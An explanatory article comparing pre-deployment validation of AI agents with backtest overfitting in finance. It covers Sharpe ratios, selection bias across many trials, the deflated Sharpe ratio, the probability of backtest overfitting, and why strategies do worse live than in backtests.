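# Validating AI agents before deployment: lessons from backtest overfitting and model risk management

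## What do a backtest and an agent benchmark have in common?

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have done on past market data. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score an AI system that acts on its own, for example by talking to customers and changing their orders. People use both to decide, before much is at stake, whether a system is good enough to use. Investment firms have used backtests this way for decades, and many have seen a strategy that did extremely well on old data lose money once it began to trade. Companies that release AI agents now face a similar decision with much less experience.

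### Trading strategies and backtests

A trading strategy is a rule that sets what to buy and sell, when, and how much. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular one that uses two moving averages. Each day the trader computes a stock's average price over the last m days and over the last n days, where m is smaller than n, and owns the stock whenever the m-day average is higher. With m at 20 and n at 100, the trader holds the stock while recent prices are above their longer-term level. Each pair of numbers gives a different strategy, and a computer can try thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

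To backtest the rule, a researcher runs a program through a price history, say ten years of closing prices, one day at a time. For each day, the program computes both averages from the prices known up to that day, determines whether an investor following the rule would have held the stock, and records the gain or loss. The result is the series of returns that the strategy would have earned.

Small unrealistic assumptions in a backtest can make its result misleading. In *Investment Model Validation*, a guide for practitioners, Simonian (2024) advises subtracting trading costs and assuming that a trade happens one or two periods after the signal, since nobody trades instantly. He also warns against testing a strategy on earlier years with today's list of companies in a stock index. Companies often enter an index because their shares have already risen, so the list contains winners that no trader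 could have identified at the time.

### The Sharpe ratio

Raw returns are a poor basis for comparing strategies, because a trader can often earn more simply by taking more risk. The usual correction is the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return ÷ standard deviation of the excess returns

The excess return is the strategy's return minus the return on a risk-free investment such as a US Treasury bill. The standard deviation measures how widely the returns scatter around their average. Suppose Treasury bills pay 3% a year. A strategy that returns 9% on average has an excess return of 6%, and if its standard deviation is 12%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. A second strategy that returns 13% on average with a standard deviation of 25% makes more money but has a lower Sharpe ratio, 0.4.

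Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, earned 18.6% a year above Treasury bills from October 1976 to March 2017, with a standard deviation of 23.5%, according to *Buffett's Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018). Its ratio of 0.79 was the highest of any US stock with a record of at least 40 years. The ratio for the stock market as a whole was 0.49. According to *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?* (Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz, 2020), a typical single stock earns about 5% a year above cash with a standard deviation of nearly 40%, so its ratio is roughly 0.13.

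Analysts normally state the Sharpe ratio per year, converting a monthly figure by multiplying it by the square root of 12. Over twelve months, the average return grows by a factor of 12, but the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 12. A strategy with a monthly excess return of 0.5% and a monthly standard deviation of 2% has a monthly ratio of 0.25 and a yearly ratio of about 0.87. This conversion assumes that one month's return doesn't affect the next, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, cautioned against using it as a general rule.

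Lo's more basic point is that any Sharpe ratio is an estimate and has some error. Under the standard assumptions that Bailey and colleagues use, a strategy with no merit has a measured annual ratio that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. About one in six worthless strategies will therefore show a ratio above 1 on one year of data, compared with about one in 44 on four years. Frazzini and colleagues found the same effect among mutual funds. The highest ratio among all 4,585 funds in their data was 3.20, but the highest among funds with at least ten years of history was 0.99. Many of the most impressive ratios belonged to funds that had existed only briefly and had a run of good returns.

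### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model run in software, called the harness, that lets it take many steps and use tools to complete a task. The harness contains the prompts, the tools, any memory the agent keeps, and the rules for trying again after an error. The model only produces text; the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as looking up an order, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose the next step. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the harness together. Rewriting one line of the prompt may therefore make the agent better or worse, even though the model is the same. A score belongs to a configuration, which is one exact combination of model, harness and settings.

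The well-known customer service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes an imaginary shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 115 tasks set in it. A second language model plays the customer. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent cannot see these instructions. It has to find out what she wants by talking to her, look up the order and follow the shop's written policy. It passes only if the return of the bottle is the sole change to the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks it passes.

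In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks. By August 2026, the highest published score listed in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) was 91.9%.

A success rate is an estimate too. With 115 tasks and a true rate of 61%, the random choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. An agent's results can also vary between runs of the same task, because language models generate text partly at random, whereas the moving-average rule always gives the same result on the same prices. Yao and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o had less than a 25% chance of passing the same retail task eight times in a row. A company that serves thousands of customers with similar requests has reason to care about that figure at least as much as about the 61%.

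A pass also doesn't guarantee that the agent followed the rules. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, and still pass. A newer customer service benchmark, *CXBench* (2026), scores procedure separately from outcome for this reason. An agent can also fail despite finding a better solution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer. The Sharpe ratio can be similarly misleading. A strategy that makes small, steady gains but very occasionally suffers a huge loss can have an excellent ratio until the loss happens.

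### A refund agent

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer writes in, the agent confirms the customer's identity, finds the order and reads the refund policy. It then pays the refund, refuses it, or hands the case to a member of staff. It is allowed to pay up to $100 without approval. Anthropic's guide illustrates grading with much the same case, including checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation.

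The retailer's developers write 200 test tasks from old support tickets, each with a known correct outcome. They try 40 configurations with different models, prompts and retry rules. The best passes 176 tasks (88%), and the developers propose to release it. A mistaken refund would lose the retailer money, and a wrongful refusal would harm a customer who may not complain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists other common failures in this kind of work, including giving wrong information, leaving transactions unfinished and misunderstanding what the customer wanted.

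### How a good score can mislead

Overfitting happens when designers fit a system to the accidents of a particular dataset and miss the general pattern. To detect it, researchers distinguish in-sample data, which they used to design or choose the system, from out-of-sample data, which they did not. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates the problem on randomly generated prices, which contain no pattern to find. A program tried every combination of entry day, holding period, maximum loss and direction of the bet. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 in-sample, but it lost money out-of-sample, with a ratio of −0.18.

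The refund agent's developers could do the same thing without meaning to. If they read the failed tasks and add an instruction to the prompt for each one, the score on those tasks will rise, even if the instructions don't help with any other customer.

Selection bias is the upward error in a score that comes from reporting the best of several attempts, and it can arise even if nobody tunes anything. Bailey and colleagues explain it with a headache pill. Suppose a useless pill has a 5% chance of passing a drug trial by luck. A researcher who tests it in 20 colours would see one colour pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64% if the tests are independent. Similarly, if all 40 of the retailer's configurations were equally good, one would still come top, and its score would probably overstate its ability. The size of the error depends on how many candidates the developers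 scored, and statisticians can estimate it if they know that number.

In this setting, each scored candidate counts as a trial, even if no one reported its score. Anthropic uses "trial" for a single attempt at a single task, which is better called a run. The refund team's 40 configurations are 40 trials, no matter how many runs each one had.

A model can be misused even if its score is accurate. Simonian defines model risk as the risk that a model is "less than robust" or that people apply it incorrectly. The retailer would be applying its agent incorrectly if it used an agent tested on refunds to handle warranty claims. A sign-off is meant to prevent this. It is a recorded decision by a named person or body to allow a system to be used for a stated purpose and within stated limits. Here, the sign-off would cover refunds of up to $100 on ordinary orders.

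### The comparison and its three questions

The parts of the two practices line up as follows.

| Quantitative finance | AI agents | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trading strategy | Configuration | One of the 40 versions |
| Price history | Task set | 200 tasks from old tickets |
| Sharpe ratio | Success rate | 88% |
| Live trading | Deployment | Real customers and real refunds |
| Investment committee | Release decision | Whoever signs for the retailer |

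The comparison is a hypothesis that needs to be tested against evidence from both fields. The main reasons to doubt it are that the signal in financial returns is very weak and that trading on a pattern changes the market. Traders who act on a pattern move prices until it fades, whereas, as Israel and colleagues put it, "cats do not begin morphing into dogs" once a program can recognise cats.

The comparison in the second row of the table is also inexact. As Simonian notes, the S&P 500 has only one history, and researchers have to wait for more data, whereas the retailer can write another 200 tasks next week.

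If the comparison holds, anyone who sees the 88% score should ask three questions. The first is whether selection has inflated it. A manager who hears only about the winning configuration cannot tell. Bailey and colleagues complained in 2014 that analysts rarely disclose how many versions they tried, which leaves investors with the same problem.

Another question is whether the result holds in new conditions. The retailer's tasks come from old tickets, and next year's customers will ask about products it does not yet sell. The gap between testing and deployment is wider if a language model plays the customer, since *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. Similarly, in finance, Simonian doubts that price data from the 1930s, when horse-drawn buggies were still in use, is of much help in understanding most of today's markets.

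The last thing they have in common is the question of who is entitled to declare the system ready. A new drug in the United States needs the approval of the Food and Drug Administration, but Simonian points out that investment products have no equivalent, so the judgement rests largely with the firms that sell them. Banks go further with their own models, which are assessed by people who did not build them. At the retailer, the developers know the agent best but also want it released. The head of customer service will have to deal with its mistakes, but depends on the developers for the 88% figure.

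## How does picking the best of many backtests mislead, and how is it corrected?

An investor who sees one excellent backtest needs to know how many others the researcher ran. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey and colleagues calculated how good the best of several backtests would look if none of the strategies had any merit. A reported result has to beat that level to count as evidence of skill.

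### The best of N worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher backtests N strategies on one year of data, and the true Sharpe ratio of every one is zero. The measured ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the strategies are independent of one another, the measured ratios behave like N random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researcher reports only the largest draw, and its average size is approximately

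E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(N·e)]

Z⁻¹[p] is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. If we subtract α from the largest of N normal draws and divide by β, theaim result approaches a standard Gumbel distribution as N grows. Here α is Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N], the level that one draw in N exceeds on average, and β is the gap between α and the slightly higher level Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(N·e)]. A standard Gumbel variable has mean γ, so the largest draw averages about α + γβ, and substituting for α and β gives the formula.

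With ten strategies, α is 1.28 and β is 0.51, so the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1.57. That is about twice Berkshire Hathaway's long-run figure of 0.79, and it takes no skill at all. (The exact average for ten draws is 1.54. The approximation improves as N grows.)

The expected maximum is at most √(2 ln N). For any positive t, e^(t·max) is at most the sum of e^(t·x) over all N draws x, and that sum averages N·e^(t²/2). Since e^(t·E[max]) is no larger than the average of e^(t·max), taking logarithms gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The draws need not be independent, so the bound also holds for strategies that resemble one another.

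Because of the logarithm, the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of trials, so most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen, which take little computing power to run. Bailey and colleagues note that a strategy with only seven on-off settings has 128 versions, enough for an expected best Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

### How long a backtest has to be

More data reduces the problem. Since the scatter of the measured ratios falls to 1/√y over y years, the expected best shrinks by √y too. Bailey and colleagues turned this round to get the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the expected best of N worthless strategies falls to a chosen level:

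minimum length in years ≈ (E[max] ÷ chosen level)² < 2 ln N ÷ (chosen level)²

With five years of data, they conclude, a researcher should try no more than 45 independent configurations. Beyond that number, the best worthless one can be expected to show a ratio of at least 1. With two years, the limit is seven. The formulas give these values:

| Independent trials | Expected best ratio, one year of data | Ceiling √(2 ln N) | Years needed to bring the expected best down to 1 |
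|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 2.76 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 3.03 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.72 | 10.6 |

A backtest that meets the minimum length may still be overfit. The calculation only identifies searches that were too big for their data.

Ordinary significance tests don't catch the problem, because they assume a single trial. In an earlier version of their experiment on random prices, Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly rule over 1,000 days. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test put the probability that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%.

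How a strategy selected this way performs afterwards depends on the market. In a simulation with purely random returns, the selected strategies had in-sample ratios between 1.2 and 2.6, but their out-of-sample ratios centred on zero, so an investor would have neither gained nor lost on average. When each simulated path was adjusted to have an average return of exactly zero over the whole period, the selected strategies went on to lose money. The researchers argue that market corrections and overcrowded trades have a similar effect in practice. However, the adjustment guarantees this result, because a path that rises in the first half has to fall in the second. Evidence from live trading is needed to show whether real strategies reverse in this way.

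### Why a hold-out set is not enough

The obvious remedy is to keep some data back. A researcher might choose the winner on the first eight years of a price history and test it on the last two. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, give five reasons to distrust this hold-out method:

- Price histories are public, so the researcher has quite likely used the held-out years already.
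- Even researchers who haven't touched the data know roughly how markets behaved in those years, and this knowledge affects what they design.
- A short history leaves too little data on either side of the split. The paper cites advice against using a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, which for a strategy that trades weekly means about 20 years. It also warns that a different choice of hold-out period can reverse the conclusion.
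- A long history can be split, but at a cost. Holding out the end deprives the design of the most recent and often most relevant data, while holding out the beginning means testing on the least relevant.
- The method takes no account of how many strategies the researcher tried.

The last objection is too broad. If a researcher picks one winner and tests it once on data that played no part in the work, the size of the earlier search doesn't bias the new result. The objection holds when the researcher sees a disappointing hold-out result, goes back for another candidate and tests again, because each new test is another chance for a useless strategy to look good by luck. Reporting the best performers in a hold-out inflates results just as reporting the best backtests does. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20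 of 852 candidate portfolios and acknowledges that its hold-out does not protect that figure from selection inflation.

One way to guarantee that a strategy has not been tuned to its test data is to wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. But six months is a very short test. Over that period, the annualised Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so many worthless strategies would do well and many good ones would fail.

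### White's Reality Check

The economist Halbert White instead simulated how good a result the whole search could produce by luck. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) tests the hypothesis that the best strategy found is no better than a benchmark, such as buying and holding the market index.

The researcher subtracts the benchmark's daily returns from those of every strategy tried, and picks the strategy with the largest average margin as the winner. To see how large a margin luck alone could produce, the researcher builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing random blocks of consecutive days from the real history. The blocks preserve the dependence between one day and the next, and using the same days for every strategy preserves the similarities among strategies. In each artificial history, the researcher subtracts each strategy's real average margin from its artificial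 one and records the largest difference. This subtraction removes any true advantage a strategy has, so the differences reflect only luck.

Suppose the winning strategy beat the index by 4% a year, and the largest margin produced by luck was at least 4% in 230 of 1,000 artificial histories. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if no strategy has any merit, is then 0.23, so the 4% margin is weak evidence that the winner has merit.

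The method requires the full return series of every strategy tried, but no formula for the maximum or estimate of how similar the strategies are. White adds that a researcher who wants to allow for other people's searches on the same data also needs the return series from those searches. The method also assumes that returns are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour stays the same throughout the history, which is doubtful for markets over several decades.

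The economist Peter Hansen also found that adding poor and irrelevant strategies to the pool can make White's test less likely to recognise a good one, as nm.dev's *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011) describes. This happens because the test treats every strategy as though it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so a volatile strategy that clearly loses money still contributes large lucky margins to the simulation. Hansen's replacement, the test for superior predictive ability, makes a less conservative correction.

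The original Reality Check was one of the two most effective methods in a 2018 simulation by Perumal and Flint, which LeCompte reports in *Methods for Mitigating Data Snooping Bias*. All the methods they tested did much better than a simple t-test. Their data and trading rules were artificial, so the ranking may not carry over to real markets.

### Higher t-statistic thresholds

Both the Reality Check and the minimum backtest length require information about the backtests that were tried. Readers of a published paper usually don't have this information, so they can only demand stronger evidence from every paper.

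The usual measure of a result's strength is the t-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error. For a Sharpe ratio, it is roughly the annual ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 0.5 over 16 years has a t-statistic of 2. Researchers traditionally accept a result at about that level because luck alone produces a value of 2 or more, in either direction, about 5% of the time, or for about five of every 100 worthless ideas tested.

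In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) applied this reasoning to factors, which are characteristics such as company size that are supposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others. Economists had published hundreds of them. After allowing for correlation among the tests and for unpublished results, they concluded that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 36 years of data to reach that level. They also argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

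Harvey and Liu, in *Backtesting*, use the same logic to lower an individual Sharpe ratio. A strategy with a ratio of 1.0 over nine years has a t-statistic of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.0027. If it was the best of 20 strategies tried, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by 20 to get 0.054. That corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.93 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.64, more than a third below the original. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that the size of the reduction depends heavily on both the number of trials and the choice of correction.

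The significance threshold gets stricter as the number of tests rises, which gives researchers a reason to undercount their tests. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) re-examined a claim that the returns on one stock factor help to predict another's. One result, with a reported p-value of 0.000194, passed the threshold of 0.00033 for 30 tests but failed the threshold of 0.00011 for 90. According to the paper, the count must reflect what the analysts actually did, and nobody may choose it after seeing which results survive.

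Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, disputes the claim that most findings are false. In *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022), he calculates from published statistics that at least 75% of findings are true on most measures, and at least 91% on the tightest. He says that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply a similar share, and that they reached the opposite conclusion by treating "insignificant" as "false". A real effect can easily produce a t-statistic of 2.5, which would fall short of a threshold of 3.0.

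Chen also questions the threshold itself, arguing in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to Be Raised?* that any new threshold depends on how many failed results researchers left unpublished. Nobody can observe those, so the data cannot determine the right threshold with much precision.

Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026) partly answer this objection in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, where they derive a threshold without assuming any total number of tests. They again arrive at 3.0, but now as the lowest defensible value. They also recommend reporting the local false discovery rate, the probability that a finding with a particular t-statistic is false. This rate addresses Chen's distinction more directly than any threshold could, since it separates the strength needed to accept a result from the probability that the result is true.

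Chen's figures offer limited reassurance to someone choosing a single strategy. They describe published academic findings, and an effect that counts as true in them may still be too small to cover its trading costs.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A t-statistic of 3.0 is the same for a researcher who tried five strategies and one who tried five thousand. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, set a bar that rises with the number of trials. Their method also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It has two parts:

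SR₀ = √V × E[max]

DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 · SR²) ]

SR₀ is the threshold, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and E[max] is the expected maximum for N trials. SR is the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, not per year, and T is the number of periods. Z is the standard normal distribution function, which converts its input to a probability. The skewness γ₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ is above 3 if extreme returns are more common than under a normal distribution.

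An online tutorial, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), gives the example of a researcher who tried 100 strategies, whose annual Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. The best strategy had an annual ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, and its returns had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

With 252 trading days in a year, the winner's daily Sharpe ratio is 2.5/√252 = 0.1575. The standard deviation across trials, also converted to daily terms, is 0.0445. The expected maximum of 100 trials is 2.53 standard deviations, so the threshold is 0.1127 per day, or 1.79 per year. The winner exceeds it by 0.0448. Multiplying this excess by √1,249 gives 1.58, and dividing by 1.24 to correct for the shape of the returns gives 1.28. The normal distribution function at 1.28 is 0.90.

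A researcher who wanted 95% confidence would therefore reject the strategy, despite its Sharpe ratio of 2.5. If it had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would have been zero and the result would have exceeded 0.9999. The shape of the returns matters less in this case than the number of trials, since normal returns with 100 trials would have given a result of 0.94.

The 0.90 means that, if the true ratio only equalled the bar, a measured ratio this high would occur about 10% of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has a 90% chance of being genuine. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing these two probabilities among five common errors. The tutorial makes the same error when it presents the calculation as the probability that the strategy is "totally spurious". To get the probability that a strategy is genuine, an investor also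 needs an estimate of how common genuine strategies are.

Running many trials on a short history can raise the required Sharpe ratio out of reach. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 139 test days and recorded 545 trials, so one of its strategies needed a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. No strategy in the paper came close. The paper counted trials that measured forecasting accuracy as well as those that measured returns. This is strict, but the researchers had looked at the results of both.

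The bar assumes that the trials are uncorrelated and the strategies have no skill, and the final figure shows only whether a strategy beats the bar, not how good it is. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) proposes a method that accounts for the selection and produces a confidence interval for the winner's true Sharpe ratio. A range is more useful than a pass or fail to an investor deciding how much money to commit.

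### When the trials resemble one another

A 20-day moving-average rule and a 21-day one will hold the stock on almost the same days, so counting them as two independent trials overstates how extensive the search was. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would give the same expected maximum result.

When strategies are correlated, many trials can amount to only a few independent ones. Suppose 100 worthless strategies all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Each measured Sharpe ratio then combines a large amount of luck that all the strategies share with a small amount of its own. Picking the highest ratio exploits only the luck that isn't shared. The expected maximum on one year of data is therefore 2.53 × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.80, where 2.53 is the expected maximum for 100 independent strategies. Three independent strategies would give 0.85, so the 100 correlated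 trials amount to slightly fewer than three independent ones.

The same effect explains why the search through 8,800 monthly rules on random prices produced a best ratio of only 1.27. With four years of data, the best of 8,800 independent trials would average about 1.9. A best ratio of 1.27 is typical of about 100 independent trials.

Real strategies don't share a single correlation, so researchers have to estimate the effective number of trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in returns. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) applies a related method to the strategies' settings rather than their returns. In *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, López de Prado and Lewis (2020) use an algorithm to cluster similar trials, then count each cluster as one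 trial.

*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters. The selected strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, below the threshold of 0.11 for nine trials. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40, so it failed even with this lenient count. Counting all 2,304 trials separately, with the same variance, would have more than doubled the threshold.

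The estimate leaves room for judgement, and independence is hard to establish, as *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) observes. A researcher who sets the algorithm to find fewer clusters will get a lower threshold. Reporting the result for both the full and effective counts would show readers how much it depends on that choice.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

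Bailey and colleagues also developed a method for testing the selection process. If choosing the strategy that performs best in-sample is worthwhile, that strategy should usually do better than most of the others on other data. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the selected strategy ranks below the median out of sample.

To estimate it, they split the history many times by a procedure they named combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. A small invented example shows how it works. A researcher has tried four strategies, W, X, Y and Z, over four quarters, with these returns in per cent:

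| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Quarter 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Quarter 3 | −2 | 2 | 7 | −1 |
| Quarter 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

W has the highest total because of a single quarter. The researcher now splits the four quarters into two in-sample and two out-of-sample quarters, in each of the six possible ways. For each split, the researcher finds the strategy with the highest in-sample total and checks its rank on the out-of-sample quarters, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

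| In-sample quarters | Winner | Winner's return on the other quarters | Rank there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | W | −2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | W | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | W | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | X | 5 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | Z | −2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | Y | −2 | 1 |

Dividing each rank by the number of strategies plus one gives a relative rank ω. The logit of ω, ln(ω/(1 − ω)), is negative for any rank below the median. Rank 1 gives an ω of 0.2 and a logit of −1.39, rank 2 gives 0.4 and −0.41, and rank 3 gives 0.6 and +0.41. Five of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 5/6, or 83%. In the same table, the winner lost money in four of the six cases, so the probability of loss is 4/6, or 67%.

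Real applications use more data and usually measure performance by the Sharpe ratio. The recommended 16 blocks can be split in half in 12,870 ways. The method requires returns for every trial over the same dates, and a performance measure that makes sense on part of the history. It requires no assumptions about how the strategies work or how their returns are distributed. It also avoids an arbitrary choice of one hold-out period, because each block is used equally often for selecting a strategy and for testing it.

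The PBO was 55% for the monthly rule on random prices, although an ordinary test had found the rule highly significant. When the search was repeated on random prices with a real seasonal effect added, the best ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the PBO fell to 13%.

They suggest rejecting a strategy if the PBO exceeds 5%, in line with the usual standard for significance tests. By that rule, they would have had to reject the strategy that exploited a real effect. In another test, they hid one strategy with a true ratio of 1 among 99 worthless ones, with 1,000 observations of each, and the PBO was between 70% and 80%. Doubling the data reduced it to between 40% and 50%. A high PBO thus shows that users cannot reliably identify the best strategy from the data, but a good one may still exist. They note that the PBO will be high if all the candidates are equally good.

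For pure noise, where returns are random and independent, the PBO averages about 50%, because luck in one half doesn't affect the other. In one of the paper's tests, PBO values were near 100% for worthless strategies, but that test adjusted each series to a ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, which again forces the winners in one half to lose in the other.

The paper compares its estimates with a theoretical calculation and reports an average error of about two percentage points. The worst estimate was 24.7%, against a theoretical value of 14.8%. The paper also puts the sampling error with 16 blocks below one percentage point, but that figure treats the 12,870 splits as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the splits reuse the same 16 blocks and overlap heavily.

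A low PBO doesn't show that a strategy makes money. The calculation uses only rankings, so a strategy that reliably loses less than its rivals will have a PBO of zero. In the example above, subtracting 15 from every return would make all four strategies lose money in every quarter but leave the PBO at 83%. The method also doesn't detect a backtest that ignores trading costs or uses information from the future, since the same mistake affects both halves of every split. And if the market changes after the data end, none of the splits will include the change.

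### Missing and misleading trials

All of these calculations depend on an honest record of the search, except for a fixed t-statistic threshold, which avoids the problem only by holding every researcher to the same standard, however many trials they ran. With the deflated Sharpe ratio, a researcher can get a better result by leaving trials out of the record. In the example with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, the result is 0.90 for 100 trials, but it rises to 0.99 if the researcher reports only ten. If there were really 1,000 trials, it should have been 0.64.

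Bailey and colleagues compare hidden trials to an old fraud. A swindler sends a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. The next month the swindler writes only to those who received the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. They can't judge that record without knowing about the other 10,230 recipients.

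Adding trials can also mislead. If the researcher in the PBO example included four more strategies that lost 20% every quarter, every in-sample winner would beat at least those four out-of-sample, and the PBO would fall from 83% to zero, even though the original four strategies would be just as unreliable. Bailey and colleagues therefore advise users to include every reasonable configuration they tried and none that was obviously bound to fail. If an optimisation program searched step by step, only the end point of each search should go into the table. They also warn against using the PBO to guide a search, because researchers would then overfit to the PBO.

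Software can make a record of trials harder to falsify. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which every strategy an AI agent proposes must pass through one evaluation program, which logs it automatically. But even a complete log covers only one project. Someone who backtests a well-known rule once has benefited from the many people who tried other rules on the same prices and published the one that worked. CXO Advisory's summary of research on this problem describes these inherited trials as difficult to account for. The approach it reports is to assume that earlier researchers tried nearly everything, group the known backtests into clusters, and base the performance threshold on the number of clusters.

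## Why do trading strategies do worse live than in backtests?

If people choose strategies by their backtests, the chosen strategies should do worse later than they did in the backtests. Researchers have measured the change in performance for amateurs' trading programs, investment banks' products and stock-market patterns from academic journals. Performance nearly always fell, but economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from selection and how much from changes in the market.

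### Amateur strategies on Quantopian

Quantopian let anyone write and backtest a trading strategy on its website. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, a 2016 paper by four of its staff (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues), compared the backtests of 888 strategies with their results on at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

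The short follow-up accounts for part of this. Over six months, luck alone gives measured ratios a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would have explained only about 11% of the variation in the measured ratios.

Other features of the backtests predicted later results better, including volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and whether the strategy hedged by holding offsetting positions to cancel out movements in the whole market. A machine-learning model that combined many features explained 17% of the variation among strategies it was not trained on. Quantpedia's *Quantopian's Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms* reproduces the study's discussion, in which the researchers warn that most of the follow-up data came from the same period, so the model may have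 learned only which type of strategy did well in those months.

The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later Sharpe ratio fell below the backtested one, as expected when users select the best backtest. The correlation between backtested and later Sharpe ratios was close to zero, as in Bailey and colleagues' simulation with random returns. It would have been negative if market corrections had made the strategies with the best backtests perform worst later.

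Counting backtests would not identify every bad backtest. The winner of the company's first contest admitted on its forum to searching the web for lists of stocks that had done well during the backtest period, then building a strategy that bought them. The strategy did very well in the one-month contest but failed when the market declined.

### Products sold by investment banks

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 rule-based strategies that 15 investment banks sold to clients, as LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, a fall of about 73%. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 earned less than cash. LeCompte concludes that the industry's habit of halving a backtested Sharpe ratio is too small a discount.

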